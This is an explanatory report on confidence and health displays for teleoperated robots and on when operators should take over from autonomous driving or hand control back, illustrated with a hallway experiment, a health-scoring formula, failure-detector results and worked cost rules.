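# Live confidence displays on teleoperated robots and operators' switching between autonomous and manual control

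## Driving a remote robot with two control modes

A person drives or commands a teleoperated robot from a distance, through a screen and a set of controls. Search teams send such robots under rubble, and nuclear plants send them into rooms that are too radioactive for people. Many can also drive themselves for part of a job, so the operator must repeatedly choose whether to steer or let the robot steer. Because the robot drives better at some moments than at others, some experimenters have added a live display to the operator's screen that shows how confident the robot is in its own performance or how healthy its sensors are. The display is meant to help the operator see when the robot's driving is getting worse and take over in time.

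A robot about 0.7 metres wide drives down a hallway with boxes in it, on a course like the one that Holly Yanco, Munjal Desai, Jill Drury and Aaron Steinfeld describe in their chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). The gap on either side of each box is 0.9 metres, which leaves the robot about ten centimetres to spare on each side. The operator sees the course only through a screen, which has the front camera's picture in the middle, the rear camera's picture at the top right (flipped, like a car mirror), a map with the robot's position on the left, and laser distance readings along the bottom. Each box has a label that gives the way to go (left, right or U-turn) and a barcode. As far as the operator knows, the robot reads its directions from the barcode.

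The operator selects one of two modes with buttons on a gamepad. In the autonomous mode, the robot ignores steering input and follows its own route. In the robot-assisted mode, the operator steers and the robot adds a correction that the operator can easily override.

The autonomous mode passes the first few boxes correctly, and the operator uses the free time to search the walls for signs of victims, which is also part of the job. Then a label reads "left" and the robot goes right. Its obstacle avoidance still works, so it hits nothing, and the video is as smooth as before. The mistake therefore looks like good driving. The operator can read a label from about 0.9 metres, and at the robot's top speed of 0.12 metres per second that leaves seven or eight seconds to compare the label on the screen with the direction the robot has displayed. An operator who spends those seconds looking at the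 wall misses the mistake, and the robot goes wrong again at the next box.

### Teleoperation, levels of autonomy and control allocation

*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots on difficult terrain, distinguishes four kinds of teleoperation. In direct teleoperation, the operator sends speed and steering commands and the robot carries them out. Safeguarded teleoperation works the same way, except that the robot refuses commands that would cause a collision. In shared control, the operator's input and the robot's own planning jointly produce the movement. In supervised autonomy, the robot navigates, and the operator sets goals and steps in when something goes wrong. The survey treats these as points on a continuum, and real systems often mix them. The hallway robot has one mode close to supervised autonomy and one close to shared control.

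Robotics researchers describe such arrangements by their level of autonomy, the degree to which a robot makes its own decisions and acts on them. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) puts teleoperation, where the person does everything, at the bottom of the scale and full autonomy at the top. This report uses "teleoperation" in its wider sense, and "manual control" to mean any mode in which the operator steers.

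*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) gives reasons for both manual and autonomous control. The case for manual control is that disaster sites are unstructured and keep changing, some decisions (such as whether a victim is alive) need a human, and high-risk industries tend to be conservative. The paper notes that the robots at Fukushima had several autonomous capabilities, but operators drove them entirely by hand because the industry did not trust the automation. Those operators were plant workers with brief training who drove for hours in hazmat suits, and autonomy could help a tired person on a bad communication link. An operator may also want the robot to drive itself for a minute while they brief the rest of the team. A robot that can change its level of autonomy during a task gives the operator some of the benefits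 of both, but the operator then has to decide when to switch.

Control allocation is how the operator divides a run between the available modes. It includes both the share of time spent in each mode and the pattern of switches between them. The share alone can hide differences between operators, since two may each spend half of a run in the autonomous mode while one switches once and the other twenty times. A takeover is a switch out of the autonomous mode into manual or robot-assisted control.

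In the hallway only the operator can make that switch. Chiou and colleagues call this human-initiative control, and contrast it with mixed-initiative control, where software also monitors performance and can change the mode itself. The ten-level automation scale in the systematic review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* includes positions in between. At level 4 the machine proposes an alternative that the person can ignore, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the machine's decision. A live confidence display does less than either. It proposes nothing and leaves the decision to switch entirely to the operator, so any benefit depends on what the operator notices and does. The advantage is that the software can't override the operator's choice of mode, which is a real hazard when both can change it.

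### Why failures are hard to notice from a distance

Like a pilot using an autopilot, a robot's operator has to catch the machine's mistakes, but the operator can be a hundred metres away or much further instead of on board. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, describe the difficulty in terms of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on around the robot, which suffers when everything arrives through an interface. A camera shows only a narrow part of the scene. The operator has to remember the rest, infer it from the map, or turn the camera to look for it, which means looking away from the path ahead.

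The sensors are also noisy. According to Yanco's chapter in Mittu and colleagues, autonomous behaviours that depend on failure-prone sensors tend to be less reliable than the automation researchers study in factories and cockpits. The operator may be judging the robot from the same sensors. When a laser rangefinder degrades, both the robot's obstacle avoidance and the distance readings on the screen get worse, so the operator loses part of the evidence just when they need it.

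Operators also have to deal with delay, which ranges from a few hundred milliseconds to several minutes for rovers on Mars, depending on distance and the communication channel. In half a second, a robot moving at 0.12 metres per second travels six centimetres, and the hallway robot has only about ten centimetres to spare on each side of a box. At one metre per second, a robot would travel half a metre before the operator saw anything. Delay makes manual steering harder, which pushes operators towards the autonomous mode, but it also makes it harder for them to see whether they should take back control.

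Watching the robot is rarely the operator's only task. In the hallway, the operator also has to find victims and, in some versions, monitor gauges. Supervision is tiring even without a competing task. Yanco and her co-authors describe two long-standing problems with having a person monitor a machine. The person's attention declines over time, and so does their skill at doing the job by hand, so an operator who takes over may be out of practice. Heavy workload can also stop operators from switching modes at all, whatever they think of the robot's driving.

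### Reliability, trust, reliance and self-confidence

Discussions of operators and robots often run four quantities together, and most of the confusion about confidence displays starts there.

A robot's reliability is how often its autonomous mode performs correctly in a given place over a given stretch. In the hallway, it is the share of boxes that the robot passes on the correct side in that mode. Reliability can change within a run, and a reliability drop is a period in which the autonomous mode makes errors it does not normally make.

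*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. For a driving robot, trust is the operator's expectation that the robot will do the task correctly. Experimenters usually measure it by asking the operator.

Reliance is the operator's actual use of the autonomous mode. Lee and See insist on distinguishing it from trust, because trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and other factors affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust the autonomous mode but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. An operator who is searching for a victim and watching two gauges may also let a robot they distrust drive itself because they have no hands free.

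Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand, not the robot's estimate of its own performance. It matters because taking over only makes sense to an operator who expects to do better than the robot. Lee and Moray, who studied operators of a simulated industrial process, explained the choice between automatic and manual control by the difference between operators' trust in the automation and their self-confidence.

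An invented case shows how the four separate. Suppose that the autonomous mode passes six boxes in ten correctly, that the operator expects it to pass nine in ten, and that the same operator expects to manage eight in ten by hand. Reliability is 0.6, trust is 0.9 and self-confidence is 0.8. This operator will probably let the robot drive, so reliance is high. If trust now fell to the true figure of 0.6, it would drop below self-confidence, and the operator would have a reason to take over even though the robot had not changed at all. Had the operator's self-confidence been 0.5, the same correction to their trust would have given them no reason to touch the button. (Real trust scores come from questionnaires and are not probabilities, so in practice the comparison is much rougher than this.)

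Calibration, in Lee and See's terms, is the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. For example, if a robot misreads about one label in ten, an operator with calibrated trust expects about that many errors and checks the labels accordingly.

Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is the opposite error. In their example, some operators at the paper mill rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both examples involve inferring an attitude from behaviour, which is risky for the reasons just given. A crew may fail to act because it trusts the automation too much or because it isn't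 watching.

An operator's trust can also match a robot's average performance yet be wrong at every moment. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows short-term changes in what the automation can do. If the hallway robot works perfectly for two thirds of a run and very badly for the rest, steady, moderate trust roughly matches its average performance. But the operator trusts it too little while it works well and too much while it works badly. A live display is meant to correct this error, which briefing the operator on the robot's average performance would not remove.

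### From falling reliability to a change of mode

A confidence indicator shows, throughout the task, the robot software's estimate of how likely it is to perform correctly. A related display shows robot health, an estimate of how far the robot's sensors or performance have degraded. The hope is that when reliability falls, either display will show it, and the operator will notice and switch to manual control. When reliability recovers, the operator should likewise see this on the display and hand control back to the robot.

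Each step can fail separately. The robot may misread a label without registering a problem, so the indicator stays high while the robot drives the wrong way. The operator may miss a drop in the indicator because they are studying a wall. Or they may see the drop and do nothing, perhaps because they doubt they could get past the boxes by hand, or because the indicator has dropped before and nothing happened.

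Trust is not one of the four events, and it is not obvious where it fits. In Lee and See's model, information from a display shapes a person's beliefs, those beliefs shape their trust, and their trust shapes their intention to rely on the automation. The resulting action changes what the automation does and therefore what the display shows next. In this model, an indicator works by changing trust. But an operator could also switch modes when the indicator changes colour, without ever revising their opinion of the robot.

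An operator who has taken over completely also has trouble deciding when to switch back, because they no longer see what the autonomous mode would have done and so have little evidence of whether it has recovered. Yanco and her co-authors chose a robot-assisted mode over pure manual control partly because it keeps the operator informed about the robot's behaviour.

This leaves the experiments to test whether displays make operators take over sooner when a takeover is appropriate, without also making them take over when the robot is driving well, and whether trust keeps pace with reliability as it falls and recovers. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) observed in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, one of the studies on the hallway course, that little was known about how feedback on a robot's confidence interacts in real time with either trust or control allocation.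 A display could prompt operators to take over at the right moment while barely changing their trust, or it could lower their trust promptly while they went on letting the robot drive.

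## What a confidence or sensor-health indicator measures

A low-confidence reading on an operator's screen can come from several sources. An experimenter may have decided in advance that the robot would fail at that spot. The software may have detected that the wheels are turning while the robot stands still, or it may have simulated the task a hundred times and found that most runs failed. How much weight the operator should give the reading depends on its source, because the software's readings can be wrong, while the experimenter's can't be, since the failure is planned.

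### A display that follows a script

In the hallway experiments, the experimenters choose in advance where the autonomous mode will turn the wrong way, so that participants meet the same drop in reliability in the same place. This schedule makes a confidence display easy to build, because the software can look up where the robot is in the schedule and show high or low confidence to match. Desai and colleagues built their displays this way.

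Suppose a run has twelve boxes and the schedule makes the robot fail at boxes 5 to 8. The displayed confidence drops as the robot approaches box 5 and recovers after box 8. The display follows the schedule and uses no sensor readings or estimates, so it never misses an error or gives a false alarm. This is a sensible way to study people, because if operators ignore the display, the experimenter can rule out display errors as the reason. But nobody could build such a display for a robot in a collapsed building, because they would have to know in advance when the robot would fail.

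Experimenters can also make a display unreliable on purpose. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave some participants a robot whose confidence report was chosen at random from five grades, to simulate a robot that assesses itself badly.

### Robot vitals and robot health

Hospitals combine a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level into a single score that shows staff which patients are in most danger. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) applies the same idea to mobile robots. It defines a vital as a signal that the software measures while the robot runs and that tends to change when the robot is in trouble. A function for each vital converts the reading into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that its performance has degraded enough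 to make poor work or a breakdown likely.

They use five vitals. The sample probabilities below are calculated by putting readings into their functions, except for the jolts entry, which describes the behaviour they intended.

| Vital | Trouble it is meant to catch | Probability of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the goal | The robot is stuck or moving away from its goal | 0.06 when the motion resembles normal progress (match score 0.3), 0.71 when it doesn't (−0.3) |
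| Vertical jolts | Rough ground that could tip the robot over | Near 0 on smooth ground, near 1 for a jolt that could topple it |
| Drift between two position estimates | Wheels spinning while the robot stays put | Rises by 0.2 for each second of drift and reaches 1 after five |
| Speed | The robot has stopped, or has exceeded its top speed | 0.10 after one second, 0.68 after three, 0.98 after five |
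| Noise in the laser scanner | The robot can't see its surroundings properly | 0.18 at a noise level that hardly affects driving, 0.88 at one that often stops the robot |

The match score in the first row measures how closely the robot's last few readings fit the pattern of normal driving, in which the robot closes in on its goal at a steady rate. The score ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The position estimates in the third row come from counting wheel turns and from a filter that combines several sensors. On slippery ground, the wheel count keeps rising while the filtered estimate stays the same.

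Ramesh and colleagues set the constants by hand after watching several robots in preliminary trials. A different robot needs different constants and perhaps different vitals. For example, a small robot topples at a gentler jolt than the sturdy Clearpath Husky they mostly used. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) keeps distance to the goal as a vital and replaces the others with forward acceleration, the rate of turning and changes in motor voltage.

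The next step combines the vitals into one probability for each moment $t$:

$$P_t = \eta \sum_{v} P(\text{suffering} \mid v)\,P(v)$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant that scales the sum back to a probability. Ramesh and colleagues set every $P(v)$ to 1, so in effect $P_t$ is the plain average of the vitals. Robot health over a stretch of time is then

$$H = \sum_{t} P_t \log P_t$$

This health indicator is information entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with its sign reversed. Entropy is expected to rise when something goes wrong, so reversing the sign makes high health mean good performance.

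With natural logarithms, $P \log P$ is zero when $P$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its minimum of −0.37 when $P$ is about 0.37. A probability of 0.05 contributes −0.15 to health, while 0.9 contributes only −0.09, so a robot that is almost certainly suffering gets a better health score than one that is almost certainly fine. The score ranks robots correctly only while the combined probability stays below about 0.37.

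The average of the five vitals may often stay low, because a single fault usually raises only one or two of them. When a robot has been standing still for five seconds with nothing else wrong, its speed vital is 0.98, its distance vital is about 0.29 and the other three are close to zero, so the average is about 0.26. The score is likely to be wrong when several serious faults coincide, which is when an operator most needs it.

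Ramesh and colleagues tested the framework on a robot that drove itself from one point to another while they added laser noise and difficult ground. In simulation, with 15 runs in each condition, average health was −0.7 without interference and between −1.22 and −1.48 with noise and rough ground together. Totals can go below −0.37 because the formula adds up values from several moments. Runs with lower average health almost always took longer, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between average health and completion time. On a real Husky, with four vitals and 14 runs in each of three conditions, the correlation was −0.77.

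These are strong correlations, but they compare whole runs, whereas an operator has to decide from moment to moment. They are also partly a result of how health is calculated, because stopping lowers a robot's health and also makes it finish later. Neither experiment counted how often a fall in health came before a failure, or how often health fell when nothing was wrong. The real robot's health did fall below −1.4 when it got stuck or failed, which suggests a threshold for calling the operator. But in the easiest condition, its health also dipped between 20 and 30 seconds into the run, when it slowed down to plan a way round some obstacles. The robot then carried on, so an operator watching a health display would have seen a warning about ordinary driving.

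Robot health can show that a robot is having trouble carrying out its plan, but not that the plan is wrong. It would probably not reflect the hallway robot's wrong turns at all, because the robot drives normally and gets steadily closer to the wrong goal it has set itself.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) computes the robot's confidence from its model of the task instead of its current motion. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) contrasts this calculation with an earlier scheme in which experts had to assign confidence values in advance to every scenario the robot might meet.

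The fullest account comes from Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. They write mainly about robots that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward or penalty for each step. A program called a solver turns the model into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. FaMSeC scores five aspects of this process:

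- Alignment with user intent: did the robot's software translate the instruction into the right goals?
- Model and data validity: do the model's predictions match what the sensors report?
- Solver quality: is the policy good enough, given the shortcuts the solver took to find it?
- Expected outcome assessment: if the robot follows its policy, how are things likely to turn out?
- Past experience: how did the robot do on similar tasks before?

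Israelsen and colleagues show how to calculate outcome assessment and solver quality, and discuss why the other three factors are difficult to compute. Solver quality is calculated by comparing the robot's solver with a more powerful, trusted one. Running the trusted solver every time would make the robot's own solver unnecessary, so *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) uses neural networks to predict the mean and spread of the rewards the trusted solver would have earned.

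Outcome assessment matters more for a confidence display. The software simulates the task many times under the robot's policy and records a score $z$ for each simulated run, such as the total reward. A designer or operator sets $z^*$, the lowest score they would accept. The calculation then finds two averages over all the runs. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs beat the standard, counting a run that falls short as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting a run that beats the standard as zero. In its simplest form, outcome assessment is

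$$I_O = \frac{\text{UPM} - \text{LPM}}{\text{UPM} + \text{LPM}}$$

which runs from −1 (every run falls short) to 1 (every run beats the standard).

One test case in Israelsen and colleagues has two equally likely outcomes, 25 and −5, and a standard of 0. The UPM is 12.5 and the LPM is 2.5, so $I_O$ is 10/15, or about 0.67. Half of the runs fail, but the score is well above the midpoint because the successes are much larger than the failures. If the user raises the standard to 10, the outcomes are 15 above and 15 below it, and $I_O$ falls to 0 even though the robot and the task haven't changed.

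Different prospects can also produce the same score. A 95% chance of 10 with a 5% chance of −38 gives 0.67 as well, but an operator would want to treat that robot differently from one that narrowly fails half its runs. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They describe a variant that counts only how often runs beat the standard, not by how much. In the test case it gives even odds, which is closer to what most people would take "confidence" to mean.

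The method can give low confidence to a robot that plans perfectly if the task is hard. In the main example, a delivery vehicle has to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. Over 10,000 simulated runs with the best possible policy, the pursuer caught the vehicle slightly more often than the vehicle got through, so the score was negative.

For a teleoperated robot, the main weakness is that the simulations use the robot's own model of the world. If dust has covered the laser scanner but the model still represents it as clean, the simulated runs go well and confidence stays high. The model and data validity factor should reflect this problem, but it is one of the three factors without a worked-out calculation.

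Another difficulty is that Israelsen and colleagues compute both factors before the task begins, as Conlon's team did with 100 simulations for each map. A live indicator would have to repeat the assessment from the robot's current position. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned indicator of this kind for a firefighting robot. The software would update a confidence value, such as an estimated probability of collision, as the robot drives, show it to the operator and use it to advise a change of mode. The paper has no results for the display.

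### Failure detectors for learned policies

Many newer robots have no explicit task model to simulate. They run a learned policy, a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction, are the most general of these. *SAFE* (2025) reports that they succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they have trained on and 30–60% on new ones. That gap has prompted much work on detecting failures as they happen, and a detector's score could feed a confidence indicator directly. Most of this work uses robot arms, so its relevance to driving is indirect.

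The *SAFE* detector computes a failure score at each step from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to movement. Its developers trained it on runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark when the mistake happened. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses scores from successful runs to choose a threshold that at most a set share of such runs, say one in ten, would ever cross. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. The limit also holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, a condition that is hard to meet at a disaster site.

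On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, the better of its two versions gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. This version's score is a running total that can't go down during a run, so it might prompt an operator to take over but couldn't show that the robot had recovered.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, use a much simpler readout. They trained a linear formula on the activations from successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains. If a typical run takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10. If the formula estimates that 80% remains at that point, the robot is 30 percentage points behind schedule. The detector raises an alarm when this gap gets too large. The calculation takes a small fraction of a millisecond, while the large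 video-watching model they compare it with takes about half a second.

They tested several detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. The table shows the share of failures each detector had caught by a given point in the run, with thresholds set so that 5% of successful runs triggered a false alarm.

| Detector | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress formula | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
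| Trained failure score, with memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Trained failure score, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Video model, without extra training | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Video model, after training on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Every detector had caught fewer than 40% of failures by the halfway point, and the best one missed nearly a quarter altogether. On a real arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks, several detectors that had done well in simulation were near chance at telling good moments from failing ones. The progress formula did best overall, but its score, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much.

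A warning also has to come early enough to be useful, and a detector can buy earliness with false alarms. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, show how wide the range is. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it leaves alone, so that 0.5 is chance. One older method gave its first alarm 16% of the way through failed runs on average, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, so it was raising alarms almost indiscriminately. Another, tested on a different policy, reached 0.81 with an average first alarm at 81% of the run. (A missed failure counts as 100% in these averages.)

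Their own system is designed to warn earlier by predicting what will happen next. One part scores the current camera image for signs of failure. The other predicts how the scene will look after the policy's next movement and scores that prediction. Either part can raise the alarm. With the two policies they tested on a set of simulated household tasks, the combination reached balanced accuracies of 0.77 and 0.87, and the first alarm came on average 33% and 40% of the way through the run.

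Some detectors instead look for erratic behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that treats conflicts between the movements a policy planned a moment ago and those it plans now as a sign of probable failure. How well this works depends heavily on the policy. In *SAFE*'s tests on unfamiliar tasks, a reduced form of the consistency check scored 85 out of 100 with one policy and 48, slightly worse than chance, with a closely related one.

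These timings don't show how much warning an operator would get. An alarm 60% of the way through a run would come before a mistake at 80% but after one at 40%. In the failed real-robot runs that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. *SAFE* reports that in simulation the alarm can come before a person would say the run had failed.

### What appears on the operator's screen

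The same score can be shown in several forms. A number preserves the most detail but takes the most attention to read. Operators may also read 0.7 as a 70% chance of success, which is not justified for most of these scores. A bar shows level and trend at a glance. With colour, an operator searching a wall for victims might still notice a change from green to red in peripheral vision, but someone has to choose the score at which the colour changes. Faces and abstract symbols, which the hallway experiments compared, also show only a few levels. Conlon's team used sentences such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with five grades from "very bad" to "very good".

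A display with only a few levels hides the score, and its designer chooses the thresholds. This makes the operator's job simpler, but the designer doesn't know whether a particular operator is busy or how serious a mistake would be that day. An alert that sounds or flashes when the signal changes helps an operator who isn't looking at the display. It suits a signal that changes rarely and clearly. The real Husky's health fluctuated a lot in the hardest condition, so an alert tied to it might have gone off repeatedly.

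### Hits, false alarms, lead time and calibration

Hit rate, false-alarm rate and lead time describe how good an indicator is, whatever its source. The hit rate is the share of moments when the robot is unreliable in which the indicator gives a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of moments when the robot is performing well in which it gives one. Lead time is how long before the error the warning appears. In the hallway, a warning as the robot reaches reading distance of a label leaves a few seconds, but there is no lead time if the warning appears after the robot has turned.

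An indicator is calibrated if its readings match how often the robot succeeds. When it shows 80%, the robot should perform correctly about 80% of the time. An indicator can rank good moments above bad ones without being calibrated. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained their score to rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. The score may separate failures from successes very well, but a reading of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure.

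Even an indicator with good hit and false-alarm rates can produce mostly unhelpful warnings. Here is an invented example. The robot is unreliable 10% of the time. The indicator gives a warning in 90% of the unreliable moments and also in 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 moments:

- 100 are unreliable, and the indicator warns in 90 of them.
- 900 are good, and the indicator warns in 90 of those too.

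The operator sees 180 warnings, of which half are true. Good moments so outnumber bad ones that a small share of them triggers as many warnings as nearly all of the bad ones. With the same indicator, a warning is less likely to be true on a more reliable robot. If the robot were unreliable only 1% of the time, the indicator would give 9 true warnings and 99 false ones.

By contrast, the robot is unreliable in only 10 of the 820 moments without a warning, so it is performing well about 99% of the time when no warning is showing. The indicator is much more useful for deciding when to look away than for deciding when to take over.

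The same arithmetic applies to the detectors for robot arms. By the end of a run, the progress formula flags 64% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues used equal numbers of failures and successes, and with that mix about 93% of alarms are true. If only one run in ten failed, about 59% of alarms would be true.

### Why a scripted display may mislead

If the display follows the script, an operator can take over whenever it drops and be right every time. That rule would be wrong half the time with the invented indicator above. The operator would have to either check the video before acting on a warning, which uses up the attention the display was meant to save, or put up with needless takeovers. They might also start ignoring the display. An experiment in which the display is never wrong can't show which of these they would do.

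The script also covers every kind of error. It shows low confidence before the robot misreads a label because the experimenter planned the misreading. A robot-health indicator would miss that error, and so would outcome assessment if the robot's model contained the wrong direction. A computed display can also fail along with the robot if both depend on the same laser scanner, whereas a scripted display keeps working.

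Operators also need experience to learn how much to trust an indicator. When every drop in the display coincides with an error, two or three drops are enough to suggest that the indicator is accurate. Operators need many more warnings to learn that an indicator is right half the time, and a short session with one or two reliability drops doesn't provide them.

A scripted display is a best case for accuracy, so a finding that operators took over promptly when its confidence reading dropped is evidence about perfect displays. It may not be the best case for timing. If it changes only when the errors begin, it gives no advance notice, whereas a detector that evaluates a movement before the robot makes it could in principle warn earlier. Experimenters could make the display more realistic without building a detector by scripting its mistakes as well as the robot's. Conlon and colleagues used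 an extreme version of this, random reports that carried no information. A display whose warnings were right half the time would be closer to what current detectors can offer.

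## When a takeover is appropriate, and how takeovers and trust are measured

When a robot's confidence indicator drops, the operator can leave the robot in autonomous mode or take over. An operator who takes over has to get their bearings, steer through a narrow gap, and pause the search for victims. A takeover is appropriate when the errors it should prevent would do more harm than this extra work and the pause in the search.

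### A cost rule for takeovers

Suppose the robot has entered a bad period and has $n$ boxes to pass before it recovers. At each box, it goes the wrong way with probability $q$ in autonomous mode and $r$ when the operator steers by hand. A wrong turn carries a penalty of $C$. Driving by hand adds a penalty of $m$ per box for the extra effort, and the switch adds a penalty of $s$.

Leaving the robot in autonomous mode costs $nqC$ on average. Taking over costs $nrC + nm + s$. Dividing both by $n$ shows that taking over pays when

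$$(q - r)\,C > m + \frac{s}{n}$$

The left side is the expected reduction in errors at each box. The right side is the extra effort per box plus that box's share of the effort of switching.

With the invented values $r = 0.05$, $C = 20$, $m = 2$, $s = 3$ and $n = 3$, the right side is 3, so $q - r$ must exceed 3/20, or 0.15. The operator should therefore take over if the robot's chance of error is above 0.20. With only one box left, the whole switching penalty applies to that box, so the right side is 5 and the threshold rises to 0.30. If the robot's chance of error is 25%, the operator should take over when three boxes are left but not when only one is.

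The penalties in the hallway experiments can stand for $C$. In their chapter in Mittu and colleagues, Yanco and her co-authors describe a score out of 100 that lost 20 points for each box passed on the wrong side. The first wrong turn added no time to the run, but the second added 60 seconds, the third 120 and the fourth 240, for a total of seven minutes. Three wrong turns were enough to bring the score below 50, the minimum for a bonus of up to $10 for finishing quickly. $C$ therefore grew as the errors mounted, which lowered the value of $q$ at which a takeover was worthwhile.

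The participants knew before they started that wrong turns carried a heavy penalty, but the experimenters didn't tell them the formula. Someone who let the robot keep driving after its first mistake may have been acting sensibly because they guessed that $C$ was low.

Operators have to guess the other quantities too. They estimate $q$ from their trust in the robot and $r$ from their self-confidence, so operators who overrate their own driving will take over too readily. A confidence indicator can improve the estimate of $q$, but it gives no information about $r$ and rarely shows how long the bad period will last.

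The rule also helps with an indicator that is often wrong. Suppose that half of its warnings are true, as in the earlier invented example, and that the robot misses every turn while it is unreliable and none while it is working well. After a warning, $q$ is 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.20, so the operator should take over, even though half of these takeovers will be unnecessary. If the penalty for a wrong turn were 5 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.65 and the operator should leave the robot alone, even though half of the warnings come before real failures. An experimenter who knows the script can see which takeovers were unnecessary, but they may still have been good decisions given what the operator knew.

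A third option is to stay in autonomous mode and check each label against the direction the robot displays. An operator who sees a mismatch knows that $q$ is 1 for that box, and at the original costs a takeover is then worthwhile even for a single box. But the operator has to check every box, including those the robot gets right.

### Handing control back

The same reasoning applies when the robot recovers. Let $q'$ be its new chance of error and $k$ the number of boxes left. Staying in manual control costs $k(rC + m)$ and handing back costs $kq'C + s$, so handing back pays when

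$$(r - q')\,C + m > \frac{s}{k}$$

If the robot has recovered completely, $q'$ is zero and, with the numbers above, each box driven by hand wastes 3 units, 1 in expected errors and 2 in effort. Handing control back is worthwhile if at least two boxes remain and makes no difference to the total if only one does.

A late return to autonomous mode is therefore an error, just as a late takeover is. An operator who steers for four boxes too many wastes 12 units. This error is easy to overlook because it may not lead to a recorded wrong turn, though it can tire the operator and perhaps make them miss a victim. It also wastes much less per box than a late takeover. If the robot is certain to go wrong, each extra box in autonomous mode loses 17 units more than driving it by hand (20 against 3). When wrong turns carry such a large penalty, an operator who can't tell whether the robot has recovered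 should usually keep steering for a while.

With three boxes ahead, the robot's chance of error must rise above 0.20 to justify a takeover and fall below 0.10 to justify a return to autonomous control. Between those values, the operator should stay in the current mode. If switching had no penalty, both thresholds would be 0.15. Some reluctance to switch is therefore correct, and researchers can't assume that an operator who ignores a modest change in reliability was slow to notice it.

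An operator who expects to hand control back after the bad period should count both the switch to manual and the switch back when deciding whether to take over. This raises the takeover threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 for three boxes, and from 0.30 to 0.45 for one box.

### Scoring operators' switches

Researchers can score switching in several ways, which may rank the same operators differently. The table below compares six ways of driving an invented run of twelve boxes, in which the autonomous mode goes wrong only at boxes 5 to 8. As before, the penalties are 3 for each box driven by hand, 20 for each wrong turn by the robot and 3 for each switch.

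| Boxes driven by hand | Switches | Takeover delay | Boxes in the better mode | Robot errors avoided | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 2 | None | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 18 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | One box | 11 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 35 |
| 2, 6 to 8, and 10 | 6 | One box | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 53 |
| 5 to 10 | 2 | None | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 24 |
| All | 0 | None | 4 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 36 |
| None | 0 | Never takes over | 8 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 80 |

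The share of the run spent in the better mode penalises both late takeovers and late returns to autonomy, but it weights them equally. It therefore scores an operator who never takes over (8 of 12) above one who steers the whole way (4 of 12), even though never taking over is more than twice as bad. The errors-avoided measure leaves out effort, so it gives a perfect score to an operator who never lets the robot drive.

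The number of switches measures how active an operator was, not whether the switches came at the right time. In the second and third rows, both operators take over one box late in the bad period and let the robot make the same wrong turn. The operator in the third row also steers past boxes 2 and 10, perhaps because a flickering indicator dropped there for a moment. This triples the number of switches and raises the cost from 35 to 53, but the takeover that mattered comes no earlier. If the operator in the third row had a display and the other did not, a researcher who counted switches might conclude that the display had made operators more alert to the robot's failures, when they were only reacting more to the display.

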